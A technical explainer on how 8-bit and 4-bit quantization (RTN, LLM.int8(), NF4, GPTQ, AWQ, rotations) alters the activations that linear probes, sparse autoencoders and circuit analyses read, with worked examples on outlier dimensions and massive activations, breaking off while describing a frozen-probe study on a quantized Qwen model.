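# How 8-bit and 4-bit quantization changes what probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis find inside language models

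## Quantization, and how rounding a weight reaches the model's activations

Quantization reduces the memory a neural network needs by storing its numbers in fewer bits. A large language model consists mostly of weights, the numbers set during training. Most developers publish these in a 16-bit format (FP16 or BF16), which researchers on this subject call full precision. A quantized copy stores each weight in 8 or 4 bits. It approximates the original, usually well if judged by the text it produces.

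People quantize models to save memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 GB for the weights alone. It needs 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. NVIDIA's A100, a common data-centre processor, has 80 GB, so the weights fit on one only when quantized. Dropbox's *Half-Quadratic Quantization of Large Machine Learning Models* (2023) reports similar figures for Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, which took 68 to 75 GB at 8 bits and 36 to 41 GB at 4 bits, depending on the method, and ran out of memory at 16 bits.

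Many researchers who want to look inside a model of this size can therefore run only a quantized copy. What they study there are its activations, the numbers that the model computes while it processes a text, and they need to know whether what they find also holds of the original. The same question arises in the other direction. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, points out that people build safety audits on the full-precision model while companies may serve a quantized one, so that the audit may describe a model nobody is using. (Some makers now release models in low precision themselves, and for some of these no 16-bit original may exist.)

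### Rounding a weight

The simplest quantization method is round-to-nearest (RTN). It divides each weight in a group by a shared scale, rounds the result to the nearest whole number and stores that number. To use the weight, the software multiplies the stored number by the scale. In Duan's version, the scale is the largest absolute value in the group divided by the largest whole number the bits allow, which is 7 at 4 bits and 127 at 8 bits.

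Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.70. At 4 bits, the step between neighbouring values is 0.70/7 = 0.1. A weight of 0.34 is 3.4 steps, which rounds to 3, so it becomes 0.3 and the rounding error is −0.04. At 8 bits, the step is 0.70/127, or about 0.0055. The same weight is about 61.7 steps, which rounds to 62, so it becomes about 0.3417. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so the largest possible error in this group is 0.05 at 4 bits and less than 0.003 at 8 bits.

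Adding a single weight of 7.0 to the group increases the 4-bit step to 1.0, so 0.34 rounds to 0, as does every other weight smaller than 0.5 in magnitude. At 8 bits, 0.34 becomes 0.33, a smaller error but still several times what it was before the outlier was added. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) identify this as the main difficulty with using one scale for many numbers, since one outlier reduces the precision of all the others. With smaller groups, each outlier affects fewer weights. Duan uses one scale for each output channel, which consists of all the weights that feed one output of a layer and can contain thousands of them. Practical 4-bit methods more often use groups of 64 or 128, so two studies that both report on "4-bit RTN" may have rounded quite differently.

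### The quantizers in common use

Round-to-nearest (RTN) uses only the weights and rounds each one independently. The better-known quantizers use information besides the weights, round weights jointly, or change the grid of values that weights are rounded to.

LLM.int8() is an 8-bit method that rounds activations as well as weights. It gives each row of activations and each column of weights its own scale. A few coordinates of the activation vector, called outlier dimensions, have far larger values than the rest, and the method keeps these in 16 bits. It doesn't need calibration data, which is sample text run through the model beforehand.

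*QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) introduced NF4, which replaces the evenly spaced grid with 16 levels taken from the quantiles of a normal distribution, so the levels are closest together near zero, where most weights lie. NF4 rounds only the weights, in blocks of 64, and needs no calibration data. The software converts the weights back to 16 bits before each multiplication. Storing a 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or more than 4 GB on a 70-billion-parameter model, which is roughly why measured 4-bit copies exceed 35 GB. Quantizing the scales as well reduces this overhead to 0.127 bits per weight.

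*GPTQ* (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) aims to keep each layer's output close to the original. The method runs calibration text through the model and rounds each layer's weights column by column. After each column, it adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error. For example, after rounding 0.34 down to 0.3, it raises the weights whose inputs tend to rise and fall with the rounded weight's input. Individual weights can end up further from their originals than under RTN while the layer's output ends up closer. GPTQ leaves activations in 16 bits.

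AWQ also rounds only weights and needs calibration text, though less of it. In *AWQ*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023) use the text to find the input channels with large activations. They multiply the weights of those channels by a factor before rounding and divide the inputs by the same factor, which reduces the rounding error on those channels. At 4 bits, their formula for the step divides by 8, whereas Duan's divides by 7. For the group above, this gives a step of 0.0875, so 0.34 rounds to 0.35 instead of 0.3.

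HQQ (half-quadratic quantization), described in the Dropbox article, works only on the weights and uses no calibration data. It adds an adjustable offset, called the zero-point, to the grid and chooses it to keep weight errors small, allowing a few large errors so that many others can be small. Quantizing Llama-2-70B this way took under five minutes.

All of these were still in common use in 2026. *Selecting a quantization method*, Hugging Face's guide for its widely used library for running open models, recommends GPTQ and AWQ for good 4-bit accuracy with calibration, and HQQ and bitsandbytes (the library behind LLM.int8() and NF4) for quantization without it. It also warns that GPTQ can overfit its calibration data. *Fast NF4 Dequantization Kernels for Large Language Model Inference* (Qi, Jiang and Annavaram, 2026) calls NF4, GPTQ and AWQ the dominant approaches. Newer formats store low-bit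 floating-point numbers instead of integers. *Compression Schemes*, part of the documentation for the model-serving program vLLM, describes one such 4-bit format, NVFP4, which covers both weights and activations and uses a local scale for every 16 values. vLLM keeps both in 4 bits on NVIDIA's Blackwell processors, but keeps the activations in 16 bits on older ones. The same file of weights can therefore produce different activations on different machines, which a study of internal representations would need to report.

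### From the weight to the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result to it. The running sum is the residual stream. Inside a layer most of the work is matrix multiplication: an input vector x, a weight matrix W, an output Wx. After quantization the matrix is W + E, where E holds the rounding errors, and the output is

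(W + E)x = Wx + Ex.

The extra term Ex enters the residual stream directly if W is the last matrix in its layer. Otherwise, it first passes through the layer's remaining steps.

The rounding errors in the weights are fixed, but the output error they cause, Ex, varies from token to token. For example, 4-bit RTN rounds the weights 0.34, 0.70 and −0.12 to 0.3, 0.7 and −0.1, giving errors of −0.04, 0 and +0.02. For a token with inputs 1, 2 and 3, the output is 1.40 instead of 1.38, an error of +0.02. For a token with inputs 3, 2 and 1, the output is 2.20 instead of 2.30, an error of −0.10.

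Part of the error is the same for both tokens. Their average input is 2, 2 and 2, which gives an error of −0.04. The two errors are then −0.04 + 0.06 and −0.04 − 0.06, where −0.04 is a constant shift that both tokens share and ±0.06 is noise that varies between them. In general, if m is the average input, Ex = Em + E(x − m). The constant part vanishes if the inputs average to zero, but in many models they do not. In *RoShift*, a paper on a different way of saving computation, Song, Seo and colleagues (2026) found that in models with the common SiLU activation function, the values in each channel of the feed-forward part centre away from zero, and that the centres hardly move from one sample of text to another. Rounding the matrices that take these values as input should therefore produce some constant shift. A quantizer that also rounds activations adds a further error, W times the rounding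 error of x, which changes with each token's values.

The size of x matters as much as the size of E, and AWQ is based on an experiment that shows this. Lin and colleagues measured perplexity, the usual measure for quantized models, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Rounding OPT-6.7B, another open model from Meta, to 3 bits raised its perplexity from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the 1% of channels with the largest weights in 16 bits lowered it only to 22.37, while keeping the 1% that multiply the largest activations lowered it to 11.39.

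Singh (2026), in *RDQ*, writes the quantized stream at a given layer as the original stream plus the sum of all errors from the layers before it. This is a useful first approximation, but it omits how those errors affect later layers, which receive a changed vector and so compute something different even where their own weights are exact. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) gives a worst-case bound in which an error from an early block (a layer in the sense used here) can grow by a factor of 1 + K at each later block, where K is the most by which that block can magnify a change in its input. If K is 0.1 and sixty blocks remain, the error could grow about 300-fold.

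Trained models stay far below this. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-32B, an open model with 64 layers, on the same text in full precision and in NVFP4, and tracked the difference between the two runs from block to block. They did the same with a copy of the model whose weights were random. Rounding changed the weights of both models by nearly the same relative amount, but at the last block the difference was 5.5 times as large in the random model. The small change in the weights therefore cannot fully explain why the error stays small in the trained model, and something about the trained network also holds it down.

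Chen and colleagues trace this to the angle between old and new error. If a block inherits an error of length 3 and adds one of length 2 at right angles to it, the result has length √(9 + 4), about 3.6. This is roughly what happens in the random model. In the trained model, the new error tends to point against the inherited one, which over the first 48 layers halved the amount that new errors added to the squared length. In the example, that gives √(9 + 2), about 3.3. This small reduction compounds across blocks. When they removed the opposing part of the new error in blocks 17 to 48 while keeping its length, the final error relative to the stream nearly tripled, and when they reversed its direction, the final error was more than eight times as large.

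In one passage they put the remaining error at about 0.15 of the length of the residual vector, and in another at about 0.245, averaged over three datasets. Most of it is a change of direction, about 12 degrees at the point where the model turns its final vector into predictions. Yet average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points. On web text the average log-loss rose by 0.019, raising perplexity by about 2%, and the most likely next token changed at roughly one position in ten. The layer that produces the predictions largely preserves the scores of the top-ranked tokens, but probes and similar tools read the altered vector directly, without that protection.

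### Probes, features and circuits

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To test whether the activations separate true statements from false ones, they might record the residual stream vector h at the last token of each of a few hundred labelled statements, then fit a direction w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is positive for true statements and negative for false ones. If the score also classifies new statements correctly, the activations contain information that a linear classifier can read, though the model itself may not use it.

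Researchers can train a new probe on the quantized model's activations or apply the old one unchanged, as a frozen probe. For a frozen probe, it matters whether quantization shifts every score equally or adds noise. Suppose the probe scores two true statements at 1.2 and 0.3 and two false ones at −0.2 and −0.9, and quantization lowers every score by 0.4. The true statements now score 0.8 and −0.1, and the false ones −0.6 and −1.3. Accuracy drops from 100% to 75% because one true statement now scores below the threshold of zero, but both true statements still rank above the false ones. A measure that depends only on ranking, such as AUROC (the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one), would not change. Moving the threshold corrects a constant shift but not noise, which can change the ranking.

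Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to list what is in a model's activations without choosing beforehand what to look for, as they must with a probe. An SAE is a small network with an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an activation vector and computes a strength for each of many thousands of directions, setting most of the strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. The SAE is called "sparse" because it is trained to reconstruct the original vector well while using few directions at a time. Each direction, with its strength on each token, is a feature. For Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, Duan uses a public SAE with 16,384 features.

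On the word "Paris" in a sentence about a holiday, an SAE might give a strength of 6 to a feature that is active on French places, 4 to one for travel and 0.3 to one for capital cities, and fail to reconstruct part of the vector. People choose these labels by looking at the texts on which a feature is active, and the labels deserve some caution. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that this procedure assumes every feature has a meaning, when some may have a computational role instead. Researchers can freeze an SAE and apply it to the quantized model, as they can with a probe, but the SAE responds differently to a shift because it sets negative strengths to zero. If rounding lowers all three strengths by 0.5, the first two features become slightly weaker and the one for capital cities disappears.

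A circuit is the set of components and connections that carry out a particular computation. A well-known one continues repeated text. If "the cat sat" occurred earlier and the text has again reached "the cat", one attention head (a component that moves information between token positions) has already recorded at the position of "sat" that "cat" came before it. A head in a later layer attends to that position and copies the word there, which makes "sat" a likely next word. Researchers establish that such a circuit exists by switching a component off, or replacing its output with its output on a different text, and measuring how the prediction changes. A quantized model may complete the phrase correctly but use its heads differently, so researchers can't tell from its answers alone whether the circuit is the same.

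Researchers who compare quantized models with their originals disagree about whether findings from probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis transfer between the two. Some hold that they transfer either way, down to about 4 bits, because the directions that matter carry strong signals and rounding error is weak by comparison. Others argue that perplexity and benchmark accuracy, the measures people use to accept a quantized model, are too coarse to support that conclusion, because many individual features can change while these averages stay flat, and the model's behaviour can shift even when an internal direction stays the same.

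## Outlier dimensions: what the early 8-bit work found

The outlier dimensions that LLM.int8() keeps in 16 bits hold some of the largest values in a transformer's activations. They should be among the internal structures most likely to survive rounding. Much of the early work on them concerned BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in masked words instead of continuing a text.

BERT-base represents each token with 768 coordinates. Every layer ends with a normalization step, which brings the vector to a standard scale, multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) looked for coordinates whose gain and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half the layers. They found two, 308 and 381. Setting the gains and biases of these two to zero in every layer changed only 48 of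 the model's roughly 110 million parameters, but it raised the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to two random coordinates raised it only to 2.31. In RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, removing two outliers raised the loss from 1.99 to 7.85.

The positions of these outlier coordinates seem accidental, since they differ between the copies of BERT-base that Google and Hugging Face distribute. The model can also learn to work without them. When Kovaleva and colleagues removed both outliers after training BERT on a sentence-similarity task, its score fell by 44.1 points, compared with 1.6 points when they removed them before that training.

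In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed how such coordinates mislead researchers who compare activation vectors using cosine similarity, a common measure that is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, one to five "rogue dimensions" dominated the measure. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

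Anyone who compares a quantized model with its original by cosine similarity runs into the same difficulty. Suppose the original activation is (180, 1, −1) and the quantized one is (180, −1, 1). Both small coordinates have changed sign, yet the cosine similarity is 0.9999. Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing first, that is, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. (Outliers distort the reconstruction scores of SAEs as well.)

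Timkey and van Schijndel also set single coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, which seems to conflict with the damage reported in *BERT Busters*. But Kovaleva and colleagues removed a coordinate from every layer at once, while Timkey and van Schijndel removed it from one of the last four layers, after which the model has little computation left to disturb.

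### The change near 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers and colleagues found that outlier dimensions made it hard to run large models in 8 bits. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and on at least 6% of the tokens. They chose 6 because, in their experiments, keeping every coordinate with values that large in 16 bits was enough to stop perplexity from getting worse. They set the other two thresholds so that their smallest model would have a single outlier. The definition is therefore tuned to these models and this quantizer, and may not suit others.

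They applied it to ten models: four versions of OpenAI's GPT-2, five models Meta trained with its Fairseq software, and EleutherAI's GPT-J. These results come from the larger models.

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Tokens affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Fairseq | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
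| GPT-J | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
| Fairseq | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

At 6.7 billion parameters, the same dimensions are outliers in every layer and on three quarters of the tokens. A text of 2,048 tokens produces about 150,000 outlier values across the model, all in six dimensions. In the most common of these, the median value is −40, while ordinary dimensions stay between about −3.5 and 3.5. In most outlier dimensions, the large values are either all positive or all negative.

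Dettmers and colleagues describe a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. This narrow range depends on comparing GPT-J with a model that a different organization trained on different data. Within the Fairseq family alone, the shift could lie anywhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion.

To test whether the models depend on these coordinates, the researchers set them to zero. The share of attention that heads gave to their most attended token dropped from about 40% to about 20%, and perplexity rose by 600 to 1,000%. Zeroing seven random coordinates instead lowered the attention share by at most 0.3% and raised perplexity by 0.1%.

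Ordinary 8-bit quantization began to fail at about the same size. With a separate scale for each row of activations and each column of weights, it raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's perplexity from 14.43 to 14.98 and the 13-billion model's from 12.45 to 16.48. The quantized 13-billion model was worse than the quantized 6.7-billion model, which scored 14.13. Separate scales for each row don't help because each row holds one token's activations, and nearly every token has the outliers. In a row whose largest value is 60, the 8-bit step is 60/127, or 0.47, so every value below 0.24 in magnitude becomes zero.

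### Multiplying in two precisions

LLM.int8() splits each matrix multiplication into a small 16-bit part and a large 8-bit part. If a token's input to a layer is (0.5, −40, 1.2) and one column of the weight matrix is (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), the exact result is 0.2 − 8 − 0.72 = −8.52.

The software first finds the coordinates in which any token has a value larger than 6 in magnitude, which here is the middle one. It separates that coordinate and its matching weight from the rest and multiplies the two in 16 bits, which gives −8.

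It then rounds the remaining inputs and weights to whole numbers. These inputs are 0.5 and 1.2, so their step is 1.2/127 and they become 53 and 127. The weights are 0.4 and −0.6, so their step is 0.6/127 and they become 85 and −127. Multiplying each rounded input by its rounded weight and adding the results gives 53 × 85 − 127 × 127 = −11,624. Multiplying that by both steps converts it back to the original scale, giving −0.5189.

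Finally, the software adds the two parts in 16 bits and gets −8.5189, which is off by about 0.001. If it had rounded all three coordinates together, the −40 would have set the step size for the inputs to 0.31. The inputs 0.5 and 1.2 would have rounded to 2 and 4 steps, and the result would have been −8.44, an error about 70 times as large. Most of that error comes from rounding the outlier's weight from 0.2 to 0.1984, a small error that multiplying by −40 makes 40 times as large. The rest comes from the coarser rounding of 0.5 and 1.2, whose errors partly cancel here.

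The 16-bit part covers about 0.1% of the coordinates, so the method still roughly halves the memory a model needs. The 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 with this method, the same as in full precision. A single large value anywhere in the input moves that coordinate into the 16-bit part for all the tokens processed with it. This matters when recording activations, because the rounding of one token's activations can depend on the other tokens.

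### Where the outliers come from

In the LLM.int8() paper, Dettmers and colleagues concluded that model size is only one of several causes of outliers, along with the amount and quality of the training data. Many researchers came to treat outliers as a product of scale because they spread to every layer at around 6.7 billion parameters. But when the paper plotted the share of affected layers against perplexity instead of size, the jump disappeared and the share grew smoothly as perplexity fell. The number of outlier dimensions also never fell as perplexity improved, but it did not always rise with size. For example, the 1.3-billion-parameter Fairseq model has four, while the larger GPT-2 has two.

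Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested other causes. They trained 6-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one training choice at a time, and then rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits. With a strong penalty on large weights (a weight decay of 0.1), average accuracy on eight tasks fell by 0.09%. With a penalty a hundred times weaker, it fell by 1.36%. Training in FP16 also gave worse results after quantization than training in BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider range.

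These differences are small, and several models scored slightly higher after quantization, so a gap of 1% is not far above the noise. The activations give clearer evidence. At the input to one attention layer, the rounding error was 6.9 times as large in the FP16 model as in the BF16 one. In an OPT model of similar size, the error was 27.7 times as large as in Cohere's best 6-billion-parameter model.

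They then trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the best settings. It averaged 77.3% before 8-bit quantization and 77.4% after, even though it is almost eight times the size at which outliers were expected to dominate. OPT-66B, the nearest comparison, lost about 42%. Size alone therefore doesn't produce outliers severe enough to ruin 8-bit quantization.

By the LLM.int8() definition, none of Cohere's 6-billion-parameter models had outliers, and neither did any of its fully trained models. But when Ahmadian and colleagues counted coordinates more than four standard deviations above the average for their token, they found 7 in the fully trained 6-billion-parameter model and 55 in one with 410 million parameters. So these models do have coordinates that stand out, but not by enough to spoil the quantization scale. Neither way of counting outliers predicted well how much quantization would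 degrade a model.

Another explanation involves attention. The softmax function makes a head's attention weights positive and sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute at the current token must still put its weight somewhere. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, observed that such heads in BERT put nearly all of it on separators, full stops and commas. The vectors that the head would copy from these tokens are close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Over 97% of the outliers they recorded in BERT fell on these tokens.

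To put 99.9% of its attention weight on one token out of 100, a head using softmax must score that token 11.5 higher than the others. The gap rises to 13.8 for 99.99% and is infinite for exactly 100%, so training keeps widening it. Normalization shrinks large vectors before they reach the attention heads, so the preceding layer has to produce very large values, the outliers, to maintain the gap.

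If this explanation is right, giving an attention head an easier way to contribute nothing should make the outliers smaller. Bondarenko and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Clipped softmax stretches the attention weights slightly and cuts them off at zero, so that a weight can be exactly zero. Gated attention multiplies each head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1. In BERT, clipped softmax reduced the largest activation from 735 to about 22. Both the standard and clipped models had a perplexity of about 4.4 to 4.5 before quantization. After weights and activations were rounded to 8 bits, the standard model's perplexity was 1,294 and the clipped model's was 4.52.

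The results were less consistent on the OPT models, which continue text as current language models do. Clipping made the quantized 125-million-parameter model worse, and the paper doesn't explain why. Gating worked at that size. At 1.3 billion parameters, the largest size tested, gating lowered the quantized model's perplexity from 990 to 30, still well above the full-precision model's 12.2.

Neither training settings nor idle heads explain why the large values sit in single coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, point out that layers read from and write to the residual stream through matrices, which can combine coordinates in any way. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the matrices to match would therefore leave the model the same. When they did this to a 200-million-parameter model, its loss hardly changed. One would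 therefore expect a large signal to be spread over many coordinates.

They also trained models with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the ordinary one but had no outlier coordinates in the stream. The researchers ruled out normalization and limited arithmetic precision as causes. They suspected Adam, the usual training algorithm, but did not claim to have proved it. They suspected it because Adam adjusts the size of each weight's update separately, which makes its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored.

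Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of GPT-2 with different algorithms and measured kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with the related RMSProp, and about 3 with plain gradient descent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reports the same contrast in a model with 12 million parameters.

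Plain gradient descent may have produced fewer outliers only because it also produced the worst model, and worse models have fewer outliers anyway. Kaul and colleagues addressed this with OrthoAdam, a version of Adam that computes its updates in rotated coordinates. Combined with a change to softmax, it reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse, a result that is hard to explain by scale or model quality.

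The change to softmax adds 1 to the denominator so that a head's weights can total less than 1. When they used this change alone, the first token was the most attended in 2% of cases, down from 53%, but the outlier dimensions remained. They conclude that first-token attention and outlier dimensions have separate causes, whereas Bondarenko and colleagues had traced outliers to the attention heads. The disagreement is probably partly due to using the word "outlier" for two different things.

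### Massive activations and super weights

An outlier dimension is large on most tokens, but a few activations are far larger and occur on only one or two tokens of a text. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four occur in a text, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the opening token and on the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of the second layer and stay nearly constant until close to the last layer.

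Massive activations are distinct from the outliers that LLM.int8() separates out. Using the LLM.int8() paper's definition, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of them contained massive activations.

Setting the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at one layer made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values left perplexity unchanged at 5.47. The model evidently depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the text. Sun and colleagues found that most of the attention in later layers goes to the tokens that hold them, and that these tokens then add nearly the same vector at every position. When they gave a small GPT-2 model a separate learned place to send unneeded attention, it developed no massive activations. This fits the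 account of idle heads well, and it leaves Adam as the better explanation for the outlier dimensions that run across all tokens.

A single weight can matter as much as an outlier dimension. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that removing one parameter out of billions can raise perplexity by three orders of magnitude and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. Such a "super weight" produces a very large activation, and keeping that activation in high precision makes simple round-to-nearest quantization competitive with more complex methods.

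Recent models still have outliers. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that activations in Google's Gemma-3 exceeded 65,536, roughly the largest number FP16 can hold, and turned into infinities. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces massive activations through the Llama and Qwen families. Mixture-of-experts models route each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies a handful of experts that are critical to the computation, and *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) found that the largest outputs of these experts in Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss occur at the start of the text. *Quantization Meets dLLMs* (2025) found both kinds of outlier in diffusion language models, which do not write from left to right, but the massive ones were spread over more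 tokens.

The mechanism behind massive activations has become clearer. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) confirms that they emerge within one layer instead of building up gradually. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that one coordinate of the input to that layer's feed-forward part controls them, and that they appear once its value passes a threshold. Work on gated attention has also continued, including a version by Qiu and colleagues in 2025. But developers have to choose outlier-free training before training starts, so researchers who download an existing model should expect to find outliers in it.

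### Whether 8-bit and 4-bit copies keep the outliers

None of these studies lists the outlier dimensions of a 16-bit model and then checks the same dimensions in its 8-bit and 4-bit copies. Ahmadian and colleagues came closest by measuring the rounding error at the input to the attention layers, which shows how much the activations change but not which dimensions are outliers afterwards.

Indirect evidence suggests that outlier dimensions survive quantization. With round-to-nearest, the largest value in a group sets the scale and is therefore stored almost exactly. If a token's largest activation in magnitude is −40, rounding its activations to 4 bits with a single scale gives a step of 40/7, or about 5.7. The −40 is preserved, but most of the other values would become zero because they are smaller than 2.9 in magnitude. LLM.int8() protects outliers by design. The common 4-bit methods leave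 activations in 16 bits, so they can alter an outlier only through errors in the weights that produce it.

Removing the outlier dimensions multiplies perplexity several times over, and removing the massive activations stops the model from working, so a quantized copy whose perplexity has risen by a few per cent is very unlikely to have lost either. Small errors in them are probably harmless. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest massive activation varies from text to text by about 5% of its size, and the model works equally well when that variation is removed.

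This reasoning doesn't apply to quantizers that fail. When Kaul and colleagues applied a very basic 4-bit method to the weights of Llama2-7B, perplexity rose from 7.7 to over 190,000. We can't tell from this increase whether the model lost its outliers, the coordinates around them, or both. In their own models, trained without outliers, perplexity rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 at 350 million parameters and from 13.3 to 13.6 at 1.4 billion.

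A working 8-bit or 4-bit copy of a model very likely keeps its outlier dimensions, though this is an inference that would be easy to check. It is also weak evidence that quantization preserves what interpretability tools find, because massive activations are nearly constant and the rogue dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel studied mostly follow a token's position and punctuation. Most of what probes and SAEs are used to find must lie in the smaller coordinates, which can lose precision when an outlier widens the quantization range.

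### Models that rescale or rotate their activations

Quantizers that handle outliers can change an analysis tool's input even before they round anything. SmoothQuant, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in 2022, shifts part of the outliers' size from the activations into the weights. Suppose a layer's input is (40, 1) and its weights are (0.1, 0.5), so the output is 4.5. Dividing the first input by 8 and multiplying its weight by 8 gives (5, 1) and (0.8, 0.5), and the output is still 4.5. The largest input is now 5 instead of 40, so a scale shared by both inputs rounds the second much more finely.

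AWQ rescales in the same way, but to reduce the error from quantizing the weights. Both methods usually fold the division into the operation just before the layer, for example by dividing the normalization gains. This leaves the residual stream's coordinates and scale unchanged, so a probe or SAE trained there needs no adjustment. A tool that reads the layer's rescaled input does need adjustment, because in the example it would read 5 instead of 40.

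QuaRot (Ashkboos and colleagues, 2024) and SpinQuant (Liu and colleagues, 2024) rotate the residual stream, using the freedom that Elhage and colleagues described. QuaRot uses a special kind of random rotation, while SpinQuant learns one. Both build the rotation into the weights after moving the normalization gains into the neighbouring matrices, because scaling each coordinate separately would give a different result after a rotation. *Neural Dimensional Analysis* (2026) lists such rotations among the main methods for low-bit models.

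A rotation spreads a large value over many coordinates. Kaul and colleagues illustrate this with a vector (0, α), which a 45-degree rotation can turn into (α/√2, α/√2). In LLaMA2-7B, spreading a single value of 2,622 evenly over all 4,096 coordinates would leave a value of about 41 in each.

After the rotation, the model computes the same function, but a direction w found in the original model no longer points the right way. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. The first is an outlier that is always 10, and the second is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. A probe w = (0, 1) with its threshold at zero separates true from false perfectly. The quantizer then rotates the stream by 45 degrees, which turns a vector (a, b) into ((a − b)/√2, (a + b)/√2).

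| | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation h | (10, 1) | (10, −1) |
| Score of w = (0, 1) on h | 1 | −1 |
| Rotated activation Rh | (6.36, 7.78) | (7.78, 6.36) |
| Score of the old w on Rh | 7.78 | 6.36 |
| Score of the rotated probe Rw = (−0.71, 0.71) on Rh | 1 | −1 |

The old probe classifies both statements as true. The rotated probe gives exactly the original scores, because rotating two vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. In this small example, the old probe still ranks the true statement above the false one. With thousands of coordinates, a random rotation leaves w almost at right angles to the direction it should match, so the ranking would also fall to about chance.

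The same applies to an SAE, whose encoder directions, decoder directions and any offset in the residual stream must all be rotated with the model. A finding about one numbered coordinate, such as the massive activations in coordinate 1415, has no counterpart in the rotated copy, because the rotation spreads that value across all the coordinates. The researcher therefore needs the rotation matrix. If it was not published, comparing the two models' token embeddings should recover it, provided that the quantizer left them in high precision. A frozen probe that has not been rotated would fail on the rotated copy even if no weights had been rounded.

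## The case that internal representations survive down to 4 bits

Most signals that probes detect are much smaller than the outlier dimensions, so their survival needs a different argument. Rounding error spreads over thousands of directions, while the signal for a property such as truth lies along one direction or a few, so very little of the error should fall along the direction that a probe uses.

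In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, an error that points in a random direction typically has a component of about 1/64 of its length along any given direction, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Chen and colleagues report an error of roughly 0.2 times the length of the residual vector in a 4-bit model. The error along a probe's direction would then be about 0.003 times the vector's length. If true and false statements differ by 0.05 times the vector's length along that direction, the error is a sixteenth of the gap and will seldom move a statement across the probe's threshold.

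This calculation assumes that rounding error favours no direction. Chen and colleagues found that it has some structure, since new errors tend to point against old ones, and part of the error can be the same for every token. Only experiments can show whether the error lines up with the directions that people want to read.

### Frozen probes on identical text

The most direct test is to apply a frozen probe to quantized copies that process the same text as the original. An independent researcher preregistered the hypotheses and analysis for such a test in August 2026. The researcher used RTN to round the weights of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open chat model from Alibaba, to 8, 4 and 3 bits.

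The study's probes tested for properties related to the welfare of AI systems. In one set of conversations, the model had a tool for ending the conversation, and an "exit" probe used its activations from earlier turns to predict whether it would use the tool. In another set, a user rejected the model's work six times, more harshly each time, and a second language model scored the frustration expressed in the model's replies. A "distress" probe separated conversations in the top third of that scale from those in the bottom third.

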